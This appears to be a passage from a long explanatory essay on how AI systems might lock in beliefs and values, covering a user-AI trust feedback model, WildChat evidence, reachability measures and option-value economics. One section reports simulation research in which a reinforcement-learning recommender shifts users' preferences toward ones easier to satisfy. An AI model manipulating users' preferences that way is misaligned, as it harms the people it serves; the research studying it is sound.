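Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each user and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means counting the other side's stated confidence at a tenth of its face value. With one AI and *N* − 1 users, the outcome depends on the product

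(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product of the number of users and the two trust values is 1 or less, beliefs converge on the true number. If it is greater than 1, they are certain to settle on a wrong one. With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81, so beliefs converge on the true number. Raising the trust to 0.11 in each direction gives 1.21, which is enough to make them settle on a wrong one.

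The dividing line is 1 because a measurement's total weight in all the users' beliefs stays bounded only if the product is below 1. The weight starts at 1, when only the user who made the measurement knows of it. If the product is 0.81, the first round trip through the AI adds 0.81, the second adds 0.81² = 0.66, and the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Everyone is overconfident, but old and new measurements end up with about the same weight, so their errors cancel out in the long run. If the product is 1.21, each round trip adds more than the last. After fifty round trips, a measurement from the beginning has a weight of about 79,000, while a new one has a weight of 1, so hardly anything that users learn later can change their minds.

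The wrong number may still be close to the right one. With 100 users and a product of 1.21, the early measurements dominate, but there are enough of them for most of their errors to cancel. By a rough calculation, the group's error would typically be 2 or 3 per cent of the error in a single measurement. The greater danger is that the group has stopped learning, so it would not correct itself if the early users shared a bias or the world changed later.

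### How easily the loop crosses the threshold

With a million users, a trust of just over 0.001 in each direction would cross the threshold, so lock-in would look almost inevitable for a popular chatbot if the AI's trust in each user stayed the same as their number grew. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows, and the same may be true of an AI. If the AI's total trust in its users is 1 however many there are, the product equals λ₂, which exceeds 1 only if users trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

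An assessor could estimate λ₂ by asking people a question, showing them an AI's answer given with the same confidence as their own, and measuring how far they move towards it. At a trust of 0.09, they move 8.3 per cent of the way to the AI's answer, and at 0.11 they move 9.9 per cent. Few experiments could reliably detect this difference. λ₁ is harder to measure because it depends on how a company uses its data.

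She can deal with this by estimating the probability that the product exceeds the threshold of 1, which is more honest than a verdict of "safe" or "locked in". If all she knows about each kind of trust is that it lies between 0.05 and 0.15, with every value equally likely, then with 100 users the product exceeds 1 in about 44 per cent of cases.

Qiu and colleagues use the model to study how beliefs become locked in, but it can also show what going back would take. Each user still has her private measurements, which the loop never corrupts. If everyone stopped trusting the AI, they would return to those measurements at once. If trust instead fell from 0.11 to 0.09 after fifty round trips, the inflated confidence would shrink by 19 per cent per round trip and take about 45 more to wear off. So people in the model can easily go back if they decide to trust the AI less, but they have little reason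 to, because by then they are extremely confident and everyone they hear from through the AI agrees with them. The lowest factor in the formula for the chance of return is therefore the chance that they notice the mistake.

### Evidence that such a loop exists

Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation with opinions instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum on four questions, including whether population decline is good for the young. The same model also played a trusted authority, which read everyone's views and broadcast a summary. In each round, the simulated people consulted the authority and revised their opinions. In all four debates, they converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, views moved from an average of about 0.5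 to about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

This shows how opinions might converge, but it is weak evidence that real people's opinions would. The experimenters told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and the simulated people all ran on the same language model, so they may have been unusually easy for the authority to persuade. They also received no new evidence from the world. A useful addition would be to remove the authority after the last round, introduce some good counter-arguments and see whether the original variety of opinion returned.

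For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT models over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and selected the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then measured diversity as the typical distance between two concepts in users' messages. If the loop exists, diversity should fall over time, and its trend should turn downwards when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaces the old one.

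Among moral, political and religious concepts, diversity fell over the year for people using GPT-4 but rose for people using GPT-3.5-turbo. The evidence on new versions was stronger. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three of the version switches the researchers could study, although other measures gave unclear or opposite results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users individually, all six measures showed a decline associated with new versions, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

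Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. Comparing the trend before and after each switch works only if nothing else changed suddenly at the same time. Less diversity is also a weaker condition than lock-in. People may ask a chatbot similar questions because they have all found the same use for it, and still disagree about politics.

### From factual beliefs to values

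The theorem is about factual beliefs. Everyone measures a true number, and a belief is false if it differs from that number. Applying the theorem to values requires two further assumptions. First, people must have moral impressions of their own that resemble independent measurements. This is doubtful, because people in the same society learn their morals from similar parents, schools and films. Second, people must treat the AI's moral views as additional evidence, which is plausible for someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive her brother.

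Part of the argument holds even if there is no moral truth. If the product is greater than 1, the group will magnify whatever way it happened to lean early on and stop responding to new considerations. The model can therefore help estimate whether people could still change their minds about values, but not whether they have settled on the wrong view.

### Simulating a recommender before its release

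The assessor can learn how people change from records of past changes instead of writing it down herself. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this for the programs that choose what appears in people's feeds. They train a model to predict each user's next choice from the company's existing records of what it showed the user and what the user picked. The model estimates the user's current preferences, then applies an assumed rule linking preferences to choices.

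Researchers test a new recommender by letting it choose items for a simulated user. The user model predicts which item she picks, adds it to her history and updates its estimate of her preferences, and then the recommender chooses again. By running this simulation for many users, a company could estimate how the recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it.

Preferences also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues need a baseline. Their ideal baseline is how a person's preferences would develop if she could see everything on offer and fully control how her tastes changed. As a rough substitute, they simulate a feed of random items and call the resulting changes "natural" preference shifts. They then estimate how much she would value the new recommender's items if her preferences had shifted naturally, and how much she would value them with her original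 preferences. A large gap between these values and the value she places on the items after using the recommender suggests that it has changed her preferences to suit its content.

They tested four recommenders on simulated users. One tried to maximise immediate engagement, and another tried to maximise long-run engagement using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The other two were versions of these that also earned reward for items users would have valued under their starting and natural preferences. The figures show the total value of the items users chose.

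| Recommender | Judged by the preferences users ended up with at each step | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Immediate engagement, with the added reward | 6.2 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-run engagement, with the added reward | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

The long-run recommender without the added reward did best by the usual measure because it shifted users' tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. Judged by users' original tastes, what they chose had slightly negative value. The long-run version with the added reward produced somewhat less engagement but mostly avoided this problem.

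These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which no company could observe. When Carroll and colleagues used the learned model to estimate those preferences, it still ranked the long-run recommenders correctly but understated the difference between them. Measured by natural preferences, the recommender without the added reward scored an estimated +2.1, but its true score was −1.1. An assessor who relied on the model would have known which recommender was worse but greatly underestimated how bad its effects were.

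The users were all simulated. Their preferences followed a model from economics in which people drift towards tastes that are convenient to hold, and the researchers designed the setting so that a recommender would gain by manipulating them. The experiment shows that when the method's assumptions roughly hold, it can recover how preferences change. Real people have beliefs and long-term commitments that the experiment leaves out. A random feed also isn't neutral. For example, if half the videos on a site are about gambling, a random selection will make gambling look normal.

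### Simulating the removal as well

To estimate reversibility, an assessor could run the same simulation for longer and remove the new recommender partway through. Suppose simulated users choose gambling videos 10 per cent of the time with a random feed, and 40 per cent of the time after a year with the new recommender. The assessor then switches them to the random feed, and after another year the figure is 15 per cent. Five of the 30 added percentage points remain, so on average 83 per cent of the change has been reversed.

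As with the fading effects of persuasion by AI, the assessor cannot tell from the average whether everyone has mostly returned or one user in six is stuck at 40 per cent. But a simulation follows each user separately, so she can see which outcome it predicts. She can also vary how long the recommender runs before she removes it, to look for a point after which fewer users return.

The predicted recovery is only a guess unless the training data include people who went through a similar recovery. A company's records come mostly from people still using the product, because those who leave stop producing data. The assessor would want histories of users who returned after a long break, or whom the company moved to a very different feed. The simulated histories in the experiment were only ten steps long, too short for a model to learn about a habit that takes years to form.

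### Measuring how much a machine can still undo

Researchers who train robots have a more direct interest in irreversibility, since a robot that knocks its work off the table cannot go on practising. Several have tried to give programs a numerical estimate of whether they could get back. The basic quantity is reachability, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define as

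R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ, using the best route from x to y

Here x is the present state of the world, y is the state to get back to, N is the number of steps the return takes, and γ is a number no greater than 1. If γ is 1, reachability is the probability of ever getting back. If γ is 0.99, a guaranteed return has a reachability of 0.82 if it takes 20 steps and 0.13 if it takes 200, so slow returns count for less.

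Asking only whether the old state is reachable gives the worst possible score to any irreversible act, large or small. A robot that has broken one vase then has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability avoids this by averaging the loss over every state *s* that the robot might want to reach:

loss = average over *s* of max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(now; *s*), 0)

For example, three vases can each be whole or broken, which gives eight possible states. Breaking one vase makes four of these states permanently unreachable, a loss of 0.5 if γ is 1. Breaking two raises the loss to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. The measure resembles Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of lock-in, in which far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards.

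The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, a simulated robot in a sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. They then used the state the world would have been in if the robot had done nothing. With this baseline, the robot earned a reward for saving a vase from the end of a belt, then put it back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the robot. They avoided both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step and including the action's delayed effects.

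An AI that tried to protect people's values could make the same mistakes. If its baseline were the values a girl holds at twelve, it would have a reason to stop her from growing up. If it instead used the values she would have had without its influence, it would have a reason to restore a prejudice it had talked her out of.

### Learning from experience what can be undone

Calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is practical only in toy worlds made of a few squares. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use less computation by training a program to put events from a robot's past into chronological order. If one event always comes before another, something irreversible probably happened between them, but if they occur in either order, the robot can probably go back and forth.

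This would be risky with values. In an assessor's records, abolition may always come after slavery, but that does not make a return to slavery impossible. The method also fails when nothing changes. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) point out in *REVERSAL-BENCH* that an object lying on the floor out of a robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order of events cannot show whether it is resting or lost. Similarly, a society whose values have not changed for a century may be content with them or unable to change them.

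Another method counts returns directly. In *Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025), a program records whether it gets back, within a fixed number of steps, to where it was before each move. The running average estimates the chance of returning within that limit. The program loses points for moves with a low estimate, and if a move turns out much worse than expected, it goes straight back to the previous square.

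In a test where a program had to walk along a cliff, this reduced falls from 2.2 per attempt to 0.004. Nearly all the benefit came from the ability to go back. Programs with only that ability fell just as rarely, while programs with only the estimates fell 2.4 times per attempt, slightly more often than ordinary ones. One likely reason the estimates didn't help is that they measure whether the program did return, not whether it could have. A program that walks steadily towards its goal never retraces its steps, so harmless progress can look irreversible.

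Even an accurate estimate may come too late. Shaik and Venkataraman built simulated tasks in which they could adjust how much of the world was irreversible. They could also save a simulation, search for a way back and then restore it, which gave them correct answers to check a program's estimates against. In one task, a robot arm had to push a cube near the edge of a table. Given one situation that would end in a fall and one that would not, the program rated the first as riskier about 98 per cent of the time. But in one of the harder versions, the cube was lost in 95 per cent of runs whether or not the program intervened. Using the simulator's correct answers did not help either, because the cube started close to the edge, already sliding, and the arm could not reach round to stop it.

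A robot that cannot tell whether it is stuck can ask a person. In *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022), a person reviews the robot's record and says whether it was already stuck at chosen moments. A stuck robot stays stuck, so each answer halves the period in which it could have become stuck, and ten questions are enough for about a thousand steps. A gambler's sister could search two years of his diary the same way with about five questions, each asking whether he could still have stopped that month. This method would mislead her if he had lost and then regained the ability to stop during those two years, as Hungarians became able to replace their constitution.

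### Why values are harder than grid worlds

Reachability assumes the robot takes the best route back, so it measures whether return is possible, not whether anyone would notice the mistake or want to return. If the council kept a post open for Aneri, her old life would have a reachability close to 1 even if police training had left her with no wish to go back.

Nobody can list all the values a society might hold, the way a designer can list the states of a grid world. A simple average would also count losing a route back to cruelty as much as losing a route back to kindness. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. This uses some values to judge the loss of others, and if the feedback comes from people whose values have already changed, the weights will reflect their new values.

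The simulators supplied correct answers by saving a state and restoring it after an experiment. Researchers can do this with an AI model but not with a person, so the methods carry over more easily to AI. But researchers retraining models have found that two models can score the same on a test and still differ in how readily they change next time. A program that treated them as being in the same state would misjudge how far one of them had returned to its earlier state.

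### Slower recovery as a warning

A system close to a threshold may show signs of it before crossing. In the earlier illustration, the gambler's habit took hold once its strength passed 5. Suppose he also bets a small fixed amount each month to keep his friends company. Now and then he bets unusually heavily over a weekend, which strengthens the habit a little, and the extra strength then fades.

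| Amount he bets for company | Level at which the habit settles | Time for half of the extra strength to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 months |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.5 months |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 18 months |

From one row to the next, his usual betting rises only modestly, but he takes far longer to return to it after a heavy weekend. At 0.2, the threshold is only 1 point above his usual level, so a big enough weekend would push him past it. If the amount he bets for company rises above about 0.21, the low level disappears and the habit climbs, slowly at first, to about 22. If he then stops betting for company, the habit falls only to 20, so he cannot undo the change this way, even though betting a little less for company would have prevented it.

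The same sign appears in the loop between users and an AI. A mistaken report loses 19 per cent of its weight with each round trip if the product is 0.81, but only 5 per cent if it is 0.95. An assessor could therefore measure how long a false rumour survives among users after somebody corrects it, and compare this with the year before. In the casino town, she could measure how long approval of gambling stays high after a popular film about it.

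This works only if the system approaches the threshold gradually and receives small shocks along the way. A parliament that entrenches a new constitution in one vote gives no such warning. The assessor also needs frequent measurements, because a yearly survey could not distinguish a three-month recovery from one that takes four and a half months.

### Why norms can tip without warning

*A research agenda for the study of social norm change* explains why changes in social norms, the shared rules about what is acceptable, are hard to predict. People often change together suddenly, and even unconsciously. Many may have reasons to change, but being the first to break a norm can have bad consequences, so they wait for one another. A popular explanation is that norms have tipping points.

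A small difference between two towns may determine whether a new habit spreads. In a hypothetical town of 100 residents, 10 will go to a new casino whatever anyone else does, another 20 will go once 10 people do, 30 more once 30 do, and the other 40 once 60 do. Each group follows the one before it, and soon all 100 are going. In an otherwise identical town where one of the first ten stays at home, only nine go. An opinion poll taken beforehand would find almost no difference between the two towns.

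Now suppose the original ten lose interest. The other 90 keep going, because each of them still sees more than enough people there. But if the council closes the casino for a season and then reopens it, nobody will go first, and it will stay empty. The same closure would not have kept people away for good while the ten were still keen. To predict this, an assessor would have to ask residents how many others would need to go before they did, and people may not know the answer until they face the choice.

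### False alarms

Most systems that show a warning sign may be far from a threshold. Suppose an assessor monitors 1,000 towns, 20 of which will tip within a year. The sign appears in 80 per cent of the towns that will tip and 10 per cent of those that will not. This gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so a town with the sign has about a 14 per cent chance of tipping. That is seven times the average risk and well worth a closer look.

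She could wait for two signs, such as slower recovery and a loss of diversity in what people say. If the second is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, both signs will appear in about 13 towns that will tip and 10 that won't, so the chance that a flagged town will tip rises to 57 per cent. But she will miss seven of the 20 towns that will tip, instead of four. The errors may well not be independent. If users start bringing only one kind of question to a chatbot, their messages will become less varied, and a rumour on that subject may also last longer, without anyone being closer to lock-in.

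Before relying on a sign, she can test it on simulated towns, some with a threshold and some without, and count how often it is wrong. Some of the towns without a threshold should recover slowly for other reasons, such as a run of bad news that keeps reviving the same fear. Otherwise the test will find fewer false alarms than real towns would produce.

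## Putting a value on being able to go back

An assessor may conclude that people would have only a 16 per cent chance of going back if a change of values proved a mistake. She cannot tell from this figure alone whether they should avoid the change. That also depends on what they would gain by changing now, how bad the mistake would be and what they could learn by waiting. In the 1970s, economists studying wild land worked out how to combine these factors.

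Suppose a company is about to release an AI assistant that remembers its users and talks with them every evening. It would be useful from the first day, but it would also change what its users want from friendship. The change would be good if talking to a patient listener made them more patient with other people, and bad if they came to prefer the assistant to their friends. Using invented numbers on a common scale, the first year's help is worth 10. After that, the change is worth 20 if it is good and −30 if it is bad, and the company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is good. If the company waits a year, its researchers will find out whether the change is good or bad without releasing anything.

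| Choice | Total if the change is good (60%) | Total if it is bad (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and nobody can go back | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 |
| Wait, then release only if the change is good | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Release now, and everyone can go back | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 | 22 |

Releasing the assistant is worth less than waiting if users can never go back, but nearly twice as much if they are certain to reverse a bad change as soon as it shows.

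### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, drew attention to a mistake that analysts make in such cases. They replace each uncertain payoff with its average. The assistant's effect after the first year averages 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 0, so an analyst who worked this way would compare 10 for releasing now with 0 for holding back, and would recommend release. She would have overlooked that the company can decide about next year after it has learned more. It can then accept the 20 and refuse the −30, which raises the value of waiting from 0 to 12. The increase is the option value:

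option value = E[max(payoff, 0)] − max(E[payoff], 0) = 12 − 0 = 12

Here E means the average over possible outcomes. Option value is never negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice she would have made without the new information.

Arrow and Fisher called this quantity quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older "option value" that comes from people's dislike of risk and can be negative. Fisher (1997) explains this in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. He also shows that quasi-option value is equivalent to the value a firm gets from being able to postpone an investment, and that postponing has value only because the firm learns something in the meantime. If the company's researchers would learn nothing in their year, waiting would be worth 0, and the company should release the assistant at once even if nobody could ever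 go back.

Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that option value differs from what the information is worth to the decision as a whole. Research is worth 12 to a company that has already committed to waiting. But a company that is free to release the assistant without research can get 10 by doing so. Research raises that to 12, so the company should pay at most 2 for it.

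Option value can matter even when the change looks much better than the alternative. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, considered a remote tract in the Mexican state of Jalisco where a wild, perennial relative of corn grows. Breeders might use the plant to develop a cheaper crop. In their partly hypothetical figures, preserving the tract had only a 25 per cent chance of bringing any such benefit. The average future benefit was $0.76 billion from preserving the land and $3.11 billion from developing it. Yet the option value was $0.33 billion, so the tract should have been developed only if the immediate gain was larger than that.

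### The break-even chance of return

These models treat development as completely irreversible, but people can sometimes go back from a change of values. Let r be their chance of doing so if the change is bad. Releasing the assistant is worth 22 if return is certain, and each failure to return costs 30. A bad change that nobody reverses has a probability of 0.4 × (1 − r), so the release is worth

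22 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 30 = 10 + 12r

This is more than the 12 from waiting when r is greater than 1/6, or about 17 per cent.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let g be the gain from changing now instead of waiting, p the chance that the change is good, and h the harm if it is bad and nobody reverses it. Changing now is better when

g > (1 − p) × (1 − r) × h

The left side is the loss from waiting, and the right side is the average harm that waiting prevents. The benefit of 20 from a good change is on neither side, because the company gets it either way. Describing how wonderful the change might be is therefore a weak argument for a quick release, except to the extent that it shows a good change is likely.

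Under this rule, an irreversible action can still be the right choice. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher as saying that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which people should then weigh against the costs in the usual way. If the assistant's effect had more than a two-thirds chance of being good, releasing the assistant would be better than waiting even if r were zero.

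### An assistant just below the line

Suppose the company gives its users the same chances that Aneri gave herself of noticing a mistake, wanting to go back and being able to. Then r is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. Releasing the assistant is worth 10 + 12 × 0.16 = 11.92 and waiting is worth 12, so the company should wait, though the difference is small.

A slight change in any of the three estimates would reverse this verdict. If the chance that users are able to go back were 0.42 instead of 0.40, r would be 0.168 and the release would be worth 12.02. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish 0.40 from 0.42. Still, a verdict this close matters little, because on these figures the wrong choice would leave the company less than 0.1 worse off, and only an estimate that is far off could lead to a serious loss.

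The company should therefore do more research on the estimate with the largest possible error that would change its decision. Suppose each estimate could turn out to be either of two equally likely values, and research would show which.

| Chance that users | Best estimate | Release becomes better above | The two possible values | What it is worth to know which |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the mistake | 0.8 | 0.83 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.08 |
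| Want to go back | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Are able to | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.20 |

The 0.73 is the average gain over two equally likely research results. If the research shows that the chance of users wanting to go back is 0.9, r is 0.288 and releasing the assistant is worth 13.46, which is 1.46 more than waiting. If the chance turns out to be 0.1, the company waits, as it would have done without the research, and gains nothing. Improving users' ability to go back by one point would raise r more than increasing their wish to by one point, but the company knows far less about the wish and would learn little more about it from most trials.

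The chance that the change is good deserves at least as much attention as reversibility. If that chance were 61 per cent instead of 60, releasing the assistant would be slightly better than waiting. If it could be either 50 or 70 per cent, finding out which would be worth 1.22, more than settling any of the three estimates in the table.

The company can also try to raise r before it releases the assistant. It might build in a month's break every year, so that users remember what their evenings used to be like. If the chance that they want to go back rose from 0.5 to 0.6 as a result, r would be 0.192 and the release would be worth 12.3. Without the break, the company would wait and get 12, so the break would be worth up to 0.3.

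### When going back costs something, or waiting teaches nothing

The example assumes that users lose nothing by going back. If each return loses them 5, perhaps because they have to rebuild neglected friendships, the release is worth 10 + 12r − 0.4 × 5 × r, or 10 + 10r. The break-even chance of return then rises from 17 to 20 per cent. Harm that users suffer before they return also raises it.

It also assumes that a year's research is certain to settle the question, which favours waiting. With r at 0.16, a 1 per cent chance that the researchers learn nothing is enough to change the answer, because waiting is then worth 0.99 × 12 = 11.88. If that chance is 50 per cent, waiting is worth only 6, and even an irreversible release is better. Before recommending delay, an assessor should ask what researchers expect to learn in the meantime and who will do the work.

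Sometimes people can learn about a change only by making it, which Fisher and Hanemann call dependent learning. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether a field is worth exploiting. By contrast, biologists can study a wild plant's medicinal uses without building on its habitat, so this learning is independent of development. The economist Myrick Freeman pointed out in 1984 that the usual argument for waiting fails when learning is dependent, and Fisher and Hanemann agree. But they doubt that dependent learning is common in environmental decisions, where the main uncertainty is usually about what development would destroy.

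It may happen more often with values. Researchers can study loneliness in advance, but they may not be able to tell what nightly conversation with this assistant does to people until some people have had it. Suppose that only a release can show whether the change is good, and that nobody can go back. Waiting is then worth 0 and releasing the assistant to everyone is worth 10. But the company could also release it to a tenth of its users first:

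- These users get a tenth of the first year's help, worth 1.
- If the change is good, the company releases the assistant to everyone, which adds 0.6 × 20 = 12.
- If it is bad, a tenth of the users are stuck with it, which subtracts 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

The limited release is worth 1 + 12 − 1.2 = 11.8, almost as much as waiting was worth when research alone could settle the question. It gives most of the benefit of learning while exposing few people to a permanent mistake.

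How well this works depends on how much of the change people must make before they learn anything. Fisher and Hanemann consider that an empirical matter. On these figures, the company would do better to release the assistant to everyone at once if a release to a tenth of users had less than a five-in-six chance of settling the question. A small release might well fail to settle it if the harm appears only when most of a user's friends also have an assistant.

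The users who know most about the assistant are also the ones whose standards it may have changed, so the company should decide before even a limited release what would count as a bad result.

### When better information reduces flexibility

Intuitively, people should keep more options open if they expect to learn more. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proved this for an all-or-nothing choice that nobody can undo. Better prospects of learning never make such a choice more attractive, because new information is useful only to someone who has kept the choice open. He also proved that a planner who decides how much farmland to pave for highways, and cannot turn a highway back into a farm, should pave less now if she expects to learn more before the next decision.

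But Epstein found that the rule fails for some other choices of degree. In one of his models, a person divides her wealth between spending now and saving for two later periods. Money she spends is gone, so saving keeps her options open. In the second period she will invest part of her savings at an uncertain return, and she may learn more about that return first.

If she expects better information later, she will be able to use her savings better, which makes saving more attractive. But she will also need less money to be equally secure in the future, so she can afford to spend more now. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money matters less to her as she gets richer. She saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

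To see how large the effect is, suppose she has £100, her savings earn nothing in the first period, and each pound she invests in the second period becomes either 25p or £4 with equal probability.

| Relative risk aversion | Saves if she will learn nothing before investing | Saves if she will learn the return first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £71.90 | £73.80 |
| 1 | £66.70 | £66.70 |
| 2 | £71.10 | £70.30 |

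The last saver keeps slightly less in reserve because she knows she will be able to use it well.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a later paper published by the research institute Resources for the Future, argues that the intuitive rule holds more widely than economists had recognised. But it finds that the rule fails when people, like the last saver, are unwilling to shift spending from one period to another.

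The decision to release the assistant is all-or-nothing, so Epstein's exception does not affect it, but the exception can affect how much the company sets aside to help users go back, which is a matter of degree. If the company expects to learn within months which users are in trouble, it can send counsellors straight to them, so it may reasonably hire fewer. A smaller reserve therefore does not always mean that people care less about being able to go back.

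### Whose scores to use

In the land example, the people who learn more next year will want roughly what the planner wants now. But a change of values may alter how people score the outcomes. The company and its users would rate a bad change at −30 today, but users who have come to prefer the assistant to their friends might rate the resulting life at +15.

Witsenhausen's *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (1974) describes two ways to plan when preferences may change. Under "assumed permanence", a planner scores everything by present preferences, as if they would never change. This is simple, but it can lead to commitments that people later regret and can reverse only at great cost. His example was American energy policy, which people judged by different criteria in 1973 than in 1953. Under the "hindsight criterion", the planner tries to satisfy the preferences people will have at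 the end. This makes sense if people grow wiser with time, an assumption he thought historians would accept "only at best as a slight trend under vast fluctuations".

Hindsight is especially risky when the planner's own choice determines what the later preferences will be. Suppose the company averages the two scores for a bad change, giving the later users' score a weight of w, to get −30(1 − w) + 15w, or −30 + 45w. Once w exceeds one ninth, the harm is below 25, and releasing the assistant beats waiting even if nobody can ever go back. If the assistant made users so devoted to it that they rated their new lives at +60, any weight above one eighteenth would be enough. The assistant would therefore look safer the more completely it won people over. Pettigrew's proposal to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones would limit this effect, but the company would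 still have to choose the weights.

### An option that nobody will want

Some economists tried to allow for changing tastes without deciding in advance which tastes are right. Tjalling Koopmans first tried this in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In a later discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision maker who gives up some satisfaction now "to leave open more doors in the future", for instance by buying machinery that can make many products. He admitted that his attempt to formalise the idea had made little progress.

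Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, succeeded by studying choices between sets of options. A diner who is unsure what she will feel like eating may prefer a restaurant that serves both steak and salad to one that serves only her present favourite. Kreps proved that people who value flexibility in a consistent way behave as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. They rate each set by what their future selves would choose from it:

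value of a set = sum over possible tastes of (chance of the taste × value of the best option to someone with that taste)

Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the diner will want salad and a 30 per cent chance that she will want steak, and that she rates the dish she wants at 10 and the other at 2. A restaurant that serves only salad is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 to her, and one that serves both is worth 10. Having steak on the menu therefore adds 2.4, even though she probably will not order it.

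On this account, an option that no future self would choose adds no value. A guaranteed way back therefore adds none if every user who adopts the assistant will prefer to keep it. The formula for the release gives the same result, since r is zero when the chance of wanting to go back is zero, and an unused way back prevents none of the harm.

People who judge by the earlier values can reply that the chance of a return is rarely exactly zero, and that a return would be worth a great deal to them. If only 2 per cent of users would want to go back, then r is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.0064, and by the earlier values this chance is worth 12 × 0.0064, or about 0.08. The contented users would give it no value, and might pay to have the option of returning removed.

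Both sides are partly right. The earlier values give people a reason to care about the option even if their later selves will not, but the option is useless if it is certain that nobody will take it. The earlier values can still help in deciding where to spend money. If the company made it effortless for users to leave, the chance that they are able to leave would rise from 40 to 100 per cent, but this would add only about 0.12 to the option's value. Raising the chance that they want to leave from 2 to 20 per cent would add about 0.69.

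The company could also let an outside panel decide whether to withdraw the assistant, much as Parfit's nobleman gave such a decision to his wife. None of the panel's members would use the assistant. They could stop the nightly conversations even if no user wanted them to end, but they could not make users miss their old friends.

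## When the test gives the wrong answer

An assessor can correctly estimate how likely a value change is to be reversed and still misjudge the change. She raises a false alarm if the change is hard to reverse but harmless or good. She misses a danger if the change does terrible harm before people reverse it, or if it happens in small steps that each look reversible.

### Changes that last because people learned something

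A man brought up to despise another religion works beside its members for ten years and comes to respect them. His chance of returning to his old contempt is tiny, since he would have to forget what he now knows about them. The formula for the chance of return gives much the same result for him as for someone who has joined a cult, because neither wants his old values back.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), a study of how desires and beliefs become irrational, suggests that the test can give the opposite of the right answer. In the fable behind the title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people adjust to fit what they can get. Because the fox's opinion depends on his reach, he should want the grapes again if someone lowered the vine. A fox who had tasted the grapes and found them sour would leave them alone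 wherever they hung. The preference that reverses when options widen is therefore the suspect one here, since the lasting preference is based on knowledge.

A permanent change in values does not by itself prove that the person has learned anything. Mongin (1991), writing on Elster, explains that Elster counts both learning and habit as irreversible, and the two look alike to an observer. A farmer who has worked in the city goes home full of nostalgia for the country. He may have compared the two lives and chosen the better one, or he may just crave what he grew up with.

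An assessor could separate the two explanations by also looking at people who moved in the opposite direction. Suppose 100 people raised on farms and 100 raised in the city each spend five years in the other place. If childhood habit determines their choice, most people in each group will choose the place where they grew up. If experience shows people that farm life is better, most people in both groups will choose the farm.

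John Stuart Mill proposed a similar comparison in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. He wanted judges who could still enjoy both. This excludes someone currently addicted to heroin, who remembers sober pleasures but can no longer feel them. People who have recovered are better judges, as are people who have been in the new state long enough to know it but could still leave.

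Widening people's options can also show whether they were content only because they expected nothing better. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, describes asking women what a government consciousness-raising programme had changed most in their lives. They answered at once, "We are cleaner now." She concludes that the programme had challenged preferences that habit, fear and low expectations can distort. The women may partly have been repeating what the programme taught them, so the evidence would be stronger if they still insisted on cleanliness years after its staff had left.

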